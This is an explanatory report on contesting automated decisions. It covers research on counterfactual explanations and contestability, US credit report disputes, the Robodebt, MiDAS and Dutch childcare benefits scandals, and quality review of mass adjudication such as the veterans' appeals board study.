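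In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) argue that this problem is hard to avoid. They define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that an institution revoke a decision. The information only has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. For simplicity, they consider only fully automated decisions.

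Useful advice on how to get a better decision covers things people can change, such as income, while evidence of discrimination usually involves things they can't easily change, such as race or age. So one explanation will rarely serve both purposes. An institution that chooses which explanation to send can also pick one that protects itself, a practice researchers have called "explanation hacking".

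Sending every explanation isn't practical. An employer's software might interview a white man but reject a Black woman, a white woman and a Black man with the same record. Changing only the Black woman's race or only her sex would not reveal the problem, so someone has to test combinations of changes. With ten yes-or-no characteristics, there are 1,023 combinations to test.

People may also fail to recognize useful evidence. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a man called Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. That is reasonable for most vegans, who may get too little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Telling him that his predicted risk would have been lower if he were not vegan helps him only if he knows why a vegan diet is linked to fatigue.

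For wrong data, Huang and Grote recommend the simplest solution, showing people their records and asking whether they are correct. That would have caught the error about the repaid car loan. For other mistakes, they would let people ask the model a limited number of "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the law and the system. They present this as one possible form of support and do not test it.

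### What should make a lender change its mind?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) set a stricter standard in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They ask what evidence should lead an institution, by its own principles, to reverse its decision.

For a loan, let y be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. Let x be her true data and x̃ the data in the lender's file. The true probability that someone with data x repays is p(x), and p̂ is the model's estimate of that probability. The lender approves applicants whose estimate is above a threshold τ. The paper then separates three decisions:

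- the normatively correct decision, which is to approve if y = 1;
- the epistemically correct decision, which is to approve if p(x) > τ;
- the actual decision, which is to approve if p̂(x̃) > τ.

A decision is normatively contestable if it differs from the normatively correct one, and epistemically contestable if it differs from the epistemically correct one. Suppose the lender requires a 90% chance of repayment. If 93% of people with the applicant's true data repay, but the model estimates 85% because of the old car loan, her refusal is epistemically contestable. If the true figure is 88%, the refusal correctly follows the lender's policy, even though 88 of every 100 people refused on that basis would have repaid. All 88 refusals are normatively contestable, but these people would find that very hard to prove because nobody can observe in advance who will repay.

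Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a counterfactual explanation is not enough to establish either kind of error. Suppose the applicant learns that the lender would have approved someone earning $10 more, and she is right that two people this similar should get the same decision. One of the decisions must be wrong, but it might be the other person's approval. The paper reaches similar results for two other common methods. LIME estimates which way each fact pushes the model's output, and Anchors finds a set of facts nearly sufficient for the result. Even when an explanation from these methods conflicts with a sound intuition, it shows at most that the model makes an error somewhere among similar cases.

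The paper identifies three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal. One is evidence that the data was incorrect and that correcting it would change the result. A lender that trusts its model has no good reason to resist a reversal on this ground.

Another is overruling evidence, relevant facts that the model never considered. A student accused of cheating might produce early drafts of an essay, and the warehouse worker her specialist's report. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that using additional facts cannot increase the expected number of normatively wrong decisions if the models make the best possible use of their data, which real models don't. Someone also still has to judge how much the new evidence should count.

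The remaining kind is predictive multiplicity, in which models that are about equally accurate overall disagree about particular people. This can happen because developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model. Suppose 70 of 100 such models would refuse the applicant and 30 would approve her. The paper proves that if her data are correct, a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of making the epistemically wrong decision.

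The split between 70 refusals and 30 approvals shows that her result depended partly on an arbitrary choice. It does not mean her refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, because if refusal is the correct answer, all 70 refusals are right and the 30 approvals are mistakes. The split is a good reason for someone to review her case, though not a strong one for reversing the decision automatically.

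Both papers conclude that ordinary counterfactual explanations are inadequate, and both propose letting people test a model with different inputs. They disagree more about discrimination. Huang and Grote consider "had you been a man, you would have been approved" strong grounds for a challenge. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately set ethical objections aside, so if sex predicted repayment, refusing a woman a loan on that basis could count as epistemically correct. Freiesleben and colleagues also mostly assume that the lender wants to find its mistakes, while Huang and Grote expect it to have reasons to hide them.

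### Five ways a challenge can fail

Information is only part of what a challenger needs. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, lists five barriers to contesting an algorithmic decision, and there are real examples of each:

- Opacity means that the person does not know the reasons. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, CMS received complaints that one of the AI contractors had sent blank or incomplete decision letters.
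- Explanation without evidence means that the person has a reason but cannot check it. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court upheld the use of a risk score from a program called COMPAS in sentencing Eric Loomis, who could not find out how the program weighted its inputs.
- Evidence without a forum means that the person has nowhere to take a challenge. International Baccalaureate students could not appeal the predictive part of their 2020 grades, whatever evidence they had.
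- A forum without standards leaves the reviewer free to decide on any basis. Stewart makes this criticism of appeals on the major online platforms, although EU law now sets a test for when platforms must reverse a decision.
- Standards without remedies means that a successful challenge changes nothing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, reported in *Supervisory Highlights Issue 32* (2024) that some companies had kept reporting accounts to credit bureaus as valid for several years after determining that they were fraudulent.

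Stewart argues that researchers and lawmakers have focused on opacity and neglected people's ability to check what they are told. Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Challengers won 101 of the 109 resolved cases in which they had some access to evidence about the system, and one of the 11 in which they had none. Those with access succeeded 94% of the time, whether the institution had given a detailed explanation or none.

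These figures do not show that access to evidence causes people to win. Stewart acknowledges that lawyers turn down cases they can't prove and that strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence. One person classified every case, and counted a borderline case as having access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims, which is itself a sign of a strong case. The paper also classifies a LinkedIn case as having access in one place and as lacking it in another. Only 11 cases were classified as lacking access, so reclassifying a few could change that group's success rate considerably.

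Stewart proposes letting people who have been refused run their own tests on the version of the model that assessed them. They would have 30 days to ask and could try up to 50 variations. In an invented example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference, though Maria would not automatically get an interview. The loan applicant could discover the lender's unlawful rule in the same way, by changing only the sex on her application.

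### Disputing a credit report

People can see and challenge the data in their credit reports. The three large US credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, collect records from lenders and other companies. Other lenders use the reports, often through scoring software. Figures on disputes do not separate errors that affected an automated decision from other errors.

If the loan applicant finds the repaid car loan on her report, she can dispute it with the bureau or the car lender. CFPB's *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?* advises contacting both. A lender that receives a dispute directly must investigate and generally report the result to her within 30 days, according to CFPB's *Credit disputes getting a clear statement of results from your furnisher*.

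If she goes to the bureau, it must normally notify the car lender and forward all the relevant information. The three bureaus do this through an electronic system called e-OSCAR. Cento Law's *e-OSCAR*, a law firm's critical account, says the system reduces disputes to short codes. Her explanation of when and how she paid off the loan might therefore reach the lender as a code for a wrong balance. In 2012 the CFPB pointed out that bureaus could not forward documents through the system, so at that time the lender would not have received her payoff letter that way.

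The bureau relies on the lender, which supplied the wrong information, to check the dispute and reply. If the lender agrees with her, it ticks a box labeled "Change Data As Shown", enters the correction and affirms that it has made the same change in its own records, according to Cento Law. But if its records still show the loan as unpaid, it may confirm the mistake in good faith.

Many people complain to the CFPB that bureaus simply accept the supplier's word, and CFPB examiners have found problems with this process. In a 2022 statement quoted by CDIA, the industry's trade association, the agency said bureaus commonly failed to investigate on time and to consider all the evidence consumers sent.

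Someone whose dispute fails can complain to the CFPB, which forwards the complaint to the company. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) counts about 5.8 million complaints about credit and other consumer reports in 2025. Of the complaints they received, companies closed 40% with non-monetary relief, such as correcting a report, and 51% with only an explanation. Most of the rest got an administrative response, which a company can use if, for example, it suspects fraud.

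The 40% is not an error rate for credit reports. One person can complain about up to four companies at once, and the CFPB says that credit repair firms and others misuse the process. The count also leaves out people who never check their reports, even if those reports contain errors. The bureaus had also described their responses inconsistently, so the CFPB issued standard categories in June 2026, according to Orrick's *CFPB announces changes to address ‘flaws’ in consumer complaint system* (2026).

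Consumers and some credit bureaus disagree about how many people disputed an error before complaining. About 90% of complainants report an earlier dispute, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025). From 2024 to mid-2025, Experian confirmed earlier disputes for about the same share or more, but Equifax confirmed them for about 37% and TransUnion for about 30%. The bureaus receive similar complaints, so much of the gap between their figures may come from how they record or look up disputes.

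A missing record could now delay people longer. In February 2026 the CFPB began telling people to dispute errors with a credit bureau and then wait up to 45 days before complaining to the agency, according to Native Finance's *CFPB Tightens Complaint Portal Rules for Credit Report Disputes* (2026). The CFPB says some credit repair firms were using complaints to get around the dispute process. The consumer group NCLC objects in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* that the agency is putting obstacles in people's way. In the CFPB's latest months of data, each of the three bureaus took more than 50 days on average to answer a complaint. At that speed, the loan applicant could spend over three months on a dispute and a complaint, and the lender that refused her could still be using the wrong figure.

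### The case against telling people everything

One objection is that people will game the system. Huang and Grote accept that someone who understands a model can adjust their answers to get approved, and that privileged people are usually better able to do this. Stewart replies that 50 tests are too few to map a complex model, and that testers have sent matched applicants to landlords since 1968 without the gaming critics might have predicted. For fraud detection, where secrecy matters more, a licensed representative would do the testing.

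The limit of 50 tests is a weaker defense than Stewart suggests. A cheat needs to find only one change that works, not map the whole model, and Maria found one on her first try. Checking documents would help more, because knowing about the 40% limit won't help anyone lie about income and debts that the lender verifies.

Companies also want to protect trade secrets and other people's privacy. With enough queries, an outsider might copy a model or infer sensitive information from it. Huang and Grote would therefore limit the number of queries, although this makes people less likely to find the evidence they need. But showing the applicant the debts in her own file reveals nothing about how the model works. When the secret is relevant to the dispute, a court or regulator can examine it privately, as the EU's Court of Justice requires in disputes over automated credit assessments.

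Critics of a right to explanation also argue that it holds software to a higher standard than human decision-makers. Stewart answers that lawyers can question a human official under oath but not a model, and that a model can repeat the same decision in thousands of cases.

The objection about overload applies to both applicants and institutions. Most applicants lack the statistical knowledge to interpret the results of 50 tests, and an institution might have to train extra models and answer every new piece of evidence. Case workers would help applicants but add to the cost. Stewart expects demand to be manageable, citing about 8 million credit disputes a year among 200 million consumers, but gives no source for the figure. Demand can also change quickly. Complaints to the CFPB about all financial products rose from about 352,400 in 2019 to 6.6 million in 2025.

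Freiesleben and colleagues respond that if an institution can't afford to support challenges, perhaps it should not automate the decision. This argument is more persuasive for a mortgage or a disability benefit than for a small store credit line. A lender could still show every rejected applicant the data it used and the rule it applied, and reserve model testing and case workers for larger loans. The woman with the repaid car loan would need only the data to find the mistake in her file, but she might need a test of the model to discover that the lender had a different limit for men.

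## Why did appeals fail to stop large automated errors?

If the woman tests the model, discovers the stricter limit for women and wins her appeal, the lender must approve her loan. But it can keep refusing other women for the same reason unless someone makes it change the limit. Government agencies in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands repeated errors in this way against tens or hundreds of thousands of people. All three places allowed appeals, and Australians who reached the independent tribunal usually won, but each agency's system still ran for about two years or more.

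None of these systems resembled today's AI. Australia's system applied a fixed formula, and Michigan's followed programmed rules. The Dutch system used an older self-learning model, but only to choose which cases staff should check.

### Robodebt and the invented debt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare. The benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight (two weeks), but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, usually a whole year. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the software spread this income evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged income was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference and, if they didn't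 send enough evidence, treated them as owing a debt.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay. But suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims A$550 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. In this simplified example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight. Her A$26,000 of pay averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, which would reduce her benefit to A$100. The software therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

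Suppose her neighbor earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and hid it while claiming the same benefit. He does owe A$5,850. The tax office has the same annual income figure for both of them, so the software can't tell them apart without payslips. The department made recipients find the payslips, sometimes for work as far back as 2010, even though it had legal powers to obtain salary records itself.

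Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and when they did, they usually had the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was steady. The source for this is the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* of the Royal Commission, a public inquiry that examined the scheme in 2022–23. Officials also tested the method in 2014 and found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand. Some of those differences may have been small, and some of the people did owe money, but officials had good reason to doubt the method before the scheme began.

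Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned in the same year that debts calculated by averaging might not comply with the law. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that the way overpayments were calculated would not change.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of those people.

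### 431 rulings that changed nothing

Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He ordered the department to recalculate the debt from actual fortnightly pay. A department lawyer found no legal error in his decision. The department didn't appeal, but it kept averaging other people's income.

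Carney ruled the same way four more times that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the Royal Commission counted 431 tribunal cases that rejected averaging as proof of an accurate debt and 114 that accepted it. Recipients won on this point in 79% of the cases, but there was only about one such win for every 1,000 people with an unlawful debt.

The department could keep these losses quiet because the tribunal's first level held private hearings and didn't publish its decisions. An appeal to the second level would have led to a public ruling. The department also failed to tell tribunal members hearing new cases about its earlier losses. That may help explain the 114 decisions in its favor, which the Royal Commission found were made without considering the relevant law.

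People who asked for an internal review were also unlikely to benefit from the rulings. The official who ran those reviews admitted she had never read a key 2017 decision, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

The Department of Social Services had one appeal under way, against a May 2018 tribunal decision, but dropped it. Internal legal advice had noted that the appeal would make the question of illegality public. One explanation for not appealing was concern about putting recipients through more litigation. The Royal Commission thought people were "entitled to be cynical" about that explanation, and said the department should have considered the legality of the whole program in any case.

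Officials who wanted to keep the scheme may also have had a financial motive for accepting individual losses rather than risking an appeal. The average unlawful debt was about A$4,100, so if the 431 debts were typical, giving them up cost the government about A$1.8 million. A public ruling against averaging would have threatened the full A$1.763 billion.

Carney's term on the tribunal ended in September 2017 and the government didn't renew it. The Royal Commission found too little evidence to infer that this was an attempt to prevent scrutiny. Carney criticized the scheme in a 2018 article. That article and another tribunal ruling led the Department of Social Services to seek advice from an outside law firm. In August 2018 the firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but nobody finalized the draft or acted on it.

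The scheme continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. Two months later, the government stopped raising debts from averaged income alone. It later canceled the existing averaged debts and promised to repay what it had collected. The Royal Commission concluded that litigation had exposed the scheme after the ombudsman failed to.

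### MiDAS and the missing weekly wages

Michigan's unemployment system, MiDAS, made a similar mistake. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). A state review of some of those cases found that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong.

A second review produced a lower figure. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it had overturned 6,872 of the 14,454 findings it had reviewed so far, or 47.5%. That is close to the 44% reported for findings in which humans worked with the system, so this review probably covered more of those cases than the first.

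In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks and then lost their job would seem to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks, including weeks when they claimed unemployment benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averages.

During its review, the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown of wages, which was often hard to get. It therefore cleared claimants when records were missing, whereas the Australian department demanded money in that situation. The 47.5% figure isn't exactly an error rate, because some reversed findings may have been true but impossible to prove.

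Many people had little chance to appeal at the time. Claimants who later sued said that the agency had sent its questions to online accounts they no longer checked, and that the system had treated a missing reply as fraud. Some learned of the fraud finding only when the state seized their tax refund, and by then the deadline to appeal could have passed.

The agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and had trained staff make these decisions instead. That protected new claimants, but people with old findings had to wait for the reviews. In 2017 the state agreed to broad reforms, according to Bridge Michigan, and later chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a $78 million contract. In 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

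### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch government pays parents an allowance that covers part of their childcare costs. From 2013, the tax administration used a self-learning model with several dozen indicators to pick out suspicious applications, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives. Staff then checked those applications by hand and could ask for more documents. The data protection authority later found that the model discriminated because one of its indicators used applicants' nationality.

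Some families came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used, rather than through the model. In 2013 officials set up a team to pursue dishonest childcare agencies, but the tax administration stopped the allowances of all the parents who used a suspect agency, sometimes without warning and before investigating any of them individually. It knowingly risked pursuing law-abiding parents.

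The worst financial harm came after a check, when the "all or nothing" approach could cost a family the whole year's allowance over a small error. Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, the allowance covers €9,600, and the parents must pay the other €2,400. If they pay only €1,800, they are €600 short, which is 5% of the cost. The tax administration would demand back all €9,600, whereas a proportionate rule might take back 5% of the allowance, or €480.

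Officials could make this worse by deciding that the parents had acted with malice or gross negligence. The parents then couldn't get a personal repayment plan and had to pay in 24 equal monthly installments of €400 in this example. If they couldn't afford that, the state could seize their car or force the sale of their home.

Parliament had made such results more likely when it created the system. The law had no hardship clause because the cabinet had rejected advice to let officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. The tax administration was also under financial pressure, because it received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that amount every year by awarding fewer benefits incorrectly.

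Unlike Carney, the Dutch courts sided with the government. The tax administration had sought rulings in favor of its hard line to set a precedent. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing approach until October 2019. The inquiry concluded that the courts had helped perpetuate a harsher application of the law than the law required, and that for years "parents never had a chance". In such a system, a low reversal rate could have looked like proof of careful decisions.

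The Council of State finally ended the approach with a ruling on October 23, 2019, and later apologized for taking a strict line for too long. DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims* (2021) puts the number of parents wrongly accused of fraud in the tens of thousands. The government promised each family at least €30,000 and then resigned over the affair in January 2021, according to DutchNews.nl (2021).

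### Would better software have helped?

The table separates the part that software played from the choices people made.

| System | What the software did | What the law, officials or courts did | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged income and calculated debts | Treated missing payslips as grounds for a debt and continued despite legal advice and tribunal rulings | Litigation and the Solicitor-General's advice |
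| MiDAS | Flagged claims and issued fraud findings | Accepted averaged wages as evidence and let findings go out without human review | The agency stopped automatic findings, and the federal government disallowed averaging |
| Dutch childcare allowance | Selected applications for checks, partly by nationality | Stopped payments to whole groups and approved full repayment for small errors | A ruling by the highest administrative court |

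Better software would probably have helped least in the Netherlands. A model that ignored nationality would have chosen whom to check more fairly, but the parents it selected would still have faced full repayment for a small mistake. In Australia, the software calculated correctly, and the error was treating the result as proof of a debt.

Automation still greatly increased the scale of the errors. When Australian staff averaged incomes by hand, they could notice that someone had worked for only part of the year. The Royal Commission considered the removal of the human element a key factor in the harm. In Michigan, the share of false findings was much lower when humans took part, though still very high.

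### One rule, thousands of identical errors

Suppose an agency's formula wrongly creates 1,000 debts a week. Two percent of the people affected file an appeal, and all of them win. After a year, the agency has made 52,000 errors and corrected 1,040. If a clearer letter doubled the appeal rate to 4%, the agency would correct 2,080, and 49,920 people would still have a wrong debt.

Now suppose the agency has to suspend the formula and reopen the other cases once 100 people have won appeals for the same reason. At 20 wins a week, it would reach 100 in the fifth week, after about 5,000 errors. It could then find the remaining 4,900 in its own records and cancel them without waiting for appeals.

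Errors that come from a single rule should be easier to correct than scattered human mistakes. An agency learns little about other files from correcting one tired examiner's misreading of a medical report. But a formula that credits someone who worked half the year with income they didn't earn will probably do the same to everyone with that work pattern. Carney's first decision gave the department most of the information it needed to find the other errors.

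The department managed tribunal cases one at a time, and neither it nor the Department of Social Services systematically reviewed them or considered how they should affect later decisions. The rulings were unpublished and each recipient knew only about their own case, so only the government could easily see the pattern. The Royal Commission called Robodebt a systemic failure on which "individual recourse to review could make no impression".

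An agency can also look for patterns by sampling its own decisions, but that works only if someone has to act on the results. The Australian department started its scheme even though it already had the 95% figure.

### Ombudsmen, test cases and class actions

An ombudsman can investigate a whole system without waiting for anyone to win an appeal. Australia's ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in January 2017, almost three years before the scheme ended. The department paused the scheme that month to make improvements. In April the ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the department resumed it.

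The ombudsman's conclusion was wrong partly because officials had hidden the truth. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the ombudsman. But the Royal Commission criticized the ombudsman's office for not getting its own legal advice or using its powers to demand missing documents. Department staff thought they could negotiate what went into the ombudsman's report.

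An ombudsman can correctly identify a problem but still depends on others to stop it and look for more victims. An August 2017 report by the Dutch ombudsman described the "disproportionately hardline" treatment of 232 families who had used one childcare agency. The responsible minister treated the case as isolated and didn't begin to doubt that view until March 2019.

A binding test case, such as the Dutch ruling of October 2019, gives an agency less choice because a higher court settles a legal question for everyone in the same position. A court can also strike down a rule because of how the agency adopted it. Bellovin's lecture slides, *Contestability*, describe a 2017 case in which the Arkansas Supreme Court found that the state had not given proper notice before introducing a new method of assessing people for home care. But an agency that loses on those grounds can usually adopt the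 same method again with proper notice.

Agencies also have some control over which cases become precedents. They appear in many similar cases, so they can pursue the ones they expect to win and drop the ones they expect to lose. The Australian government avoided a public ruling by abandoning its 2018 appeal, while the Dutch tax administration sought favorable rulings. A wrong ruling in a test case can harm everyone it applies to. Dutch parents might have been better off for a while if lower courts had ruled inconsistently, since some parents could have won.

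The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing tribunal decisions with important legal conclusions and bringing them to senior officials' attention. It also recommended a legal duty to help the ombudsman with investigations. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, though some only in principle. Publication would have let Robodebt recipients cite Carney's reasoning in their own appeals, but somebody would still have had to reopen the cases of people who never appealed.

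A class action can bring money to those people. In an earlier Michigan case that Bellovin describes, Walter Barry and others lost welfare because a database, which also didn't use AI, wrongly showed that they were wanted for felonies. They sued together in federal court and won.

The Robodebt class action began in November 2019, the same month the government stopped using averaged income as the sole basis for debts, so it did more to compensate people than to prevent new errors. In 2021 the court approved a settlement of about A$112 million and declared that debts based only on averaged income were invalid. The government did not admit liability. *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021) reports that almost a third of the roughly 648,000 group members got no payment. Many of them may not have had unlawful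 averaged debts, because the group had about 215,000 more members than there were people with such debts.

In 2021, the judge saw little evidence that senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission later found such evidence, and in June 2026 the court set aside the first settlement and approved another A$475 million. The new settlement also covers a claim for misfeasance in public office, a deliberate or reckless abuse of official power. About 125,000 people are due to receive compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

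Lawsuits of this size are slow and expensive. The court allowed up to A$60 million for administering the new settlement, on top of the compensation, and awarded A$35 million of the compensation to the company that funded the case. It approved the new settlement more than nine years after Carney's first ruling, and in August the funder took the dispute over its share to an appeals court (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). *Robodebt victims share in millions* (SBS News, 2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the value of the debts it unlawfully claimed.

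## Can errors be found without waiting for an appeal?

Australian officials had evidence against Robodebt before anyone appealed, because their own 2014 test showed that debts based on averaged income rarely matched hand calculations. Many agencies routinely check their own decisions, usually a sample, without waiting for an appeal. This is called quality assurance. It can catch errors affecting people who never appeal, and it can find false grants as well as false denials. But it only corrects errors if reviewers recognize them and someone then fixes them.

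### Choosing which decisions to check

In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021), ACUS, a US federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, compares four ways to choose cases for review and suggests combining methods.

| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Check every decision | Leaves no case out | Impractical in mass adjudication |
| Random sample | Represents all decisions, so it can measure the error rate | Reviewers spend much of their time on easy cases |
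| Stratified random sample, with extra cases from chosen groups | Gives more information about suspected problems | Can systematically miss other problems |
| Targeted selection | Goes straight to known problems | Can miss unknown ones |

If reviewers see a draft decision before the agency issues it, the agency can fix a mistake before it harms anyone. Later feedback may also have less effect. In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a 2021 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), Ho, Marcus and Ray warn that judges may ignore feedback that arrives weeks or months after a decision. But early review can slow decisions down and interfere with judges' independence.

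An agency can also look for patterns in the cases it loses on appeal. The Social Security Administration (SSA) sorts judges' mistakes in disability cases into 156 types and displays them on "heat maps". If one judge keeps making a mistake, SSA can offer that judge training. If judges across the country make it, the policy may be unclear, and SSA has clarified some of its rules for this reason. Reversals come from an unrepresentative set of cases, so they are better for finding problems than for estimating how often errors occur.

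Targeted reviews can also bias the decisions they are meant to improve. In the early 1980s, SSA's Bellmon Review initially singled out judges who approved an unusually large share of claims. Reviewers who examine only these judges will find wrongly approved claims but few wrongly denied ones, and the judges may conclude that denying claims is safer. Lawsuits and political opposition eventually ended the program.

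### How many files are enough?

The number of randomly chosen decisions an agency needs to check is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the error rate it expects, d is the margin of error it will accept, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. To estimate a 5% error rate to within one percentage point, it needs 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825 files. If it drew many such samples, about 95% of them would give an answer within a point of the true rate.

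The number of files needed hardly depends on the total number of decisions. An agency that makes 100,000 decisions a year needs about 1,790 files, and an insurer that makes 50 million needs 1,825. Halving the margin of error to half a percentage point takes four times as many files. The inspector general's 13% estimate for Medicare Advantage refusals had such a wide range because it came from only 247 files.

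A random sample large enough to estimate the overall error rate can still include too few files from a small group to estimate that group's rate reliably. Suppose 1% of claimants have handwritten medical records, and software gets 20% of their cases wrong but only 4.85% of everyone else's. The overall error rate is 5%, which looks normal. A random sample of 1,825 files would include about 18 from this group, and an estimate based on 18 files could easily be off by 18 points. The agency would need a separate sample of about 680 files from the group to get within three points. When it calculates the overall rate, it must weight each group by its share of all decisions, or the extra files will make the rate look too high.

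The formula also assumes that reviewers can tell which decisions are wrong. A larger sample does not help if reviewers approve decisions that contain mistakes.

### The veterans' board experiment

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears cases from veterans who dispute a decision about disability or other benefits. Veterans who lose there can appeal to the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The court often remands a case, sending it back to the board for more work or a new decision.

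In 1998 the board set up a quality review program to measure its accuracy and reduce remands. A team of full-time staff attorneys reviewed a random 5% to 10% of judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote the judge a memo, and the judge could correct the draft before the board issued it. People made and checked the decisions without AI.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016 to test whether the program worked. One of the researchers, David Ames, had been in charge of it. The test was possible because cases were selected for review at random. The reviewed and unreviewed cases were therefore alike on average, and the review was the only systematic difference between them. If the attorneys had picked the hardest cases, the court might have sent more of those back even if the review had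 improved them.

The review had no appreciable effect on appeals or remands. *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, a SIEPR article by two of the researchers, adds that even decisions the attorneys had declared free of error were about as likely to be appealed as decisions they had not reviewed.

The study was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation for its result. Suppose the attorneys reviewed 30,000 of 600,000 cases and the court sent back 6% of the unreviewed decisions. If the review made no difference, chance would rarely push the rate for reviewed cases below 5.7% or above 6.3%. A program that prevented a tenth of remands would have lowered the rate to 5.4%, a drop the researchers could have detected.

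### Why 94% accuracy meant so little

Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019) reports that the board told Congress and the public for more than a decade that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. But when veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had called error-free, the court sent back about three-quarters of them.

These two figures don't necessarily conflict. If veterans appeal 8% of decisions and the court sends back 75% of those, 6% of all decisions come back. A 94% accuracy rate would be correct if none of the other decisions contained a mistake. But the 2021 report by Ho and colleagues cites evidence from the board that errors were about as common in the cases nobody appealed as in all cases.

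When the attorneys and the court judged the same decisions, the attorneys found inadequate reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate, according to SIEPR. For example, if the court found it in 60 of 100 decisions, the attorneys would find it in only 10. The choice of which cases to appeal can't explain this gap, because both groups judged the same cases.

Ho and colleagues concluded that the program probably failed because of its design. The team was supposed to correct errors, but every error it recorded lowered the accuracy rate that the board advertised. Stricter attorneys would have helped veterans but made the board look worse. Ames told Stanford News that his team had spent its time producing "an essentially arbitrary number that glossed over quality problems".

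The board reasonably objects to using remands as a measure of error. In comments on a later audit, it pointed out that the court completely reversed only one or two dozen decisions a year, out of 7,000 to 9,000 appeals. Most remands come from an agreement between the veteran and the government, often because the board explained its decision poorly, so a remand doesn't show that the veteran should have won. But reducing remands was one of the program's goals, and a veteran whose case comes back has to wait for another decision either way.

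*Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that neither court orders nor internal management will fix such problems alone. It proposes combining outside intervention, oversight by the people affected, and better management inside the agency. Its detailed recommendations are based on a pilot that Ames designed at the board. The 2021 report adds a simple test for any quality program. If the court sends back decisions that reviewers approved at the same rate as decisions they never saw, the agency should reconsider its definition of an error. The report also recommends publishing case data without names so that outsiders can check the accuracy rate.

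One of the researchers has since extended the argument to civil courts. Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) argue that due process must cover how courts ensure accuracy across all their cases, as well as the procedures for people who are able to use them. This would address a weakness in *Goldberg* and *Mathews*, since a right to a hearing does little for someone who never asks for one.

### Did the board fix its program?

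When the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the Board of Veterans' Appeals, the board's checks on decisions before release could leave errors uncorrected. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, told a House subcommittee that the board's reviewers recorded only errors they considered "undebatable". Most of the review team had to agree before it could send the judge any feedback. The judge could then ignore the feedback, and the board didn't check whether anyone had corrected the mistake before the decision went out.

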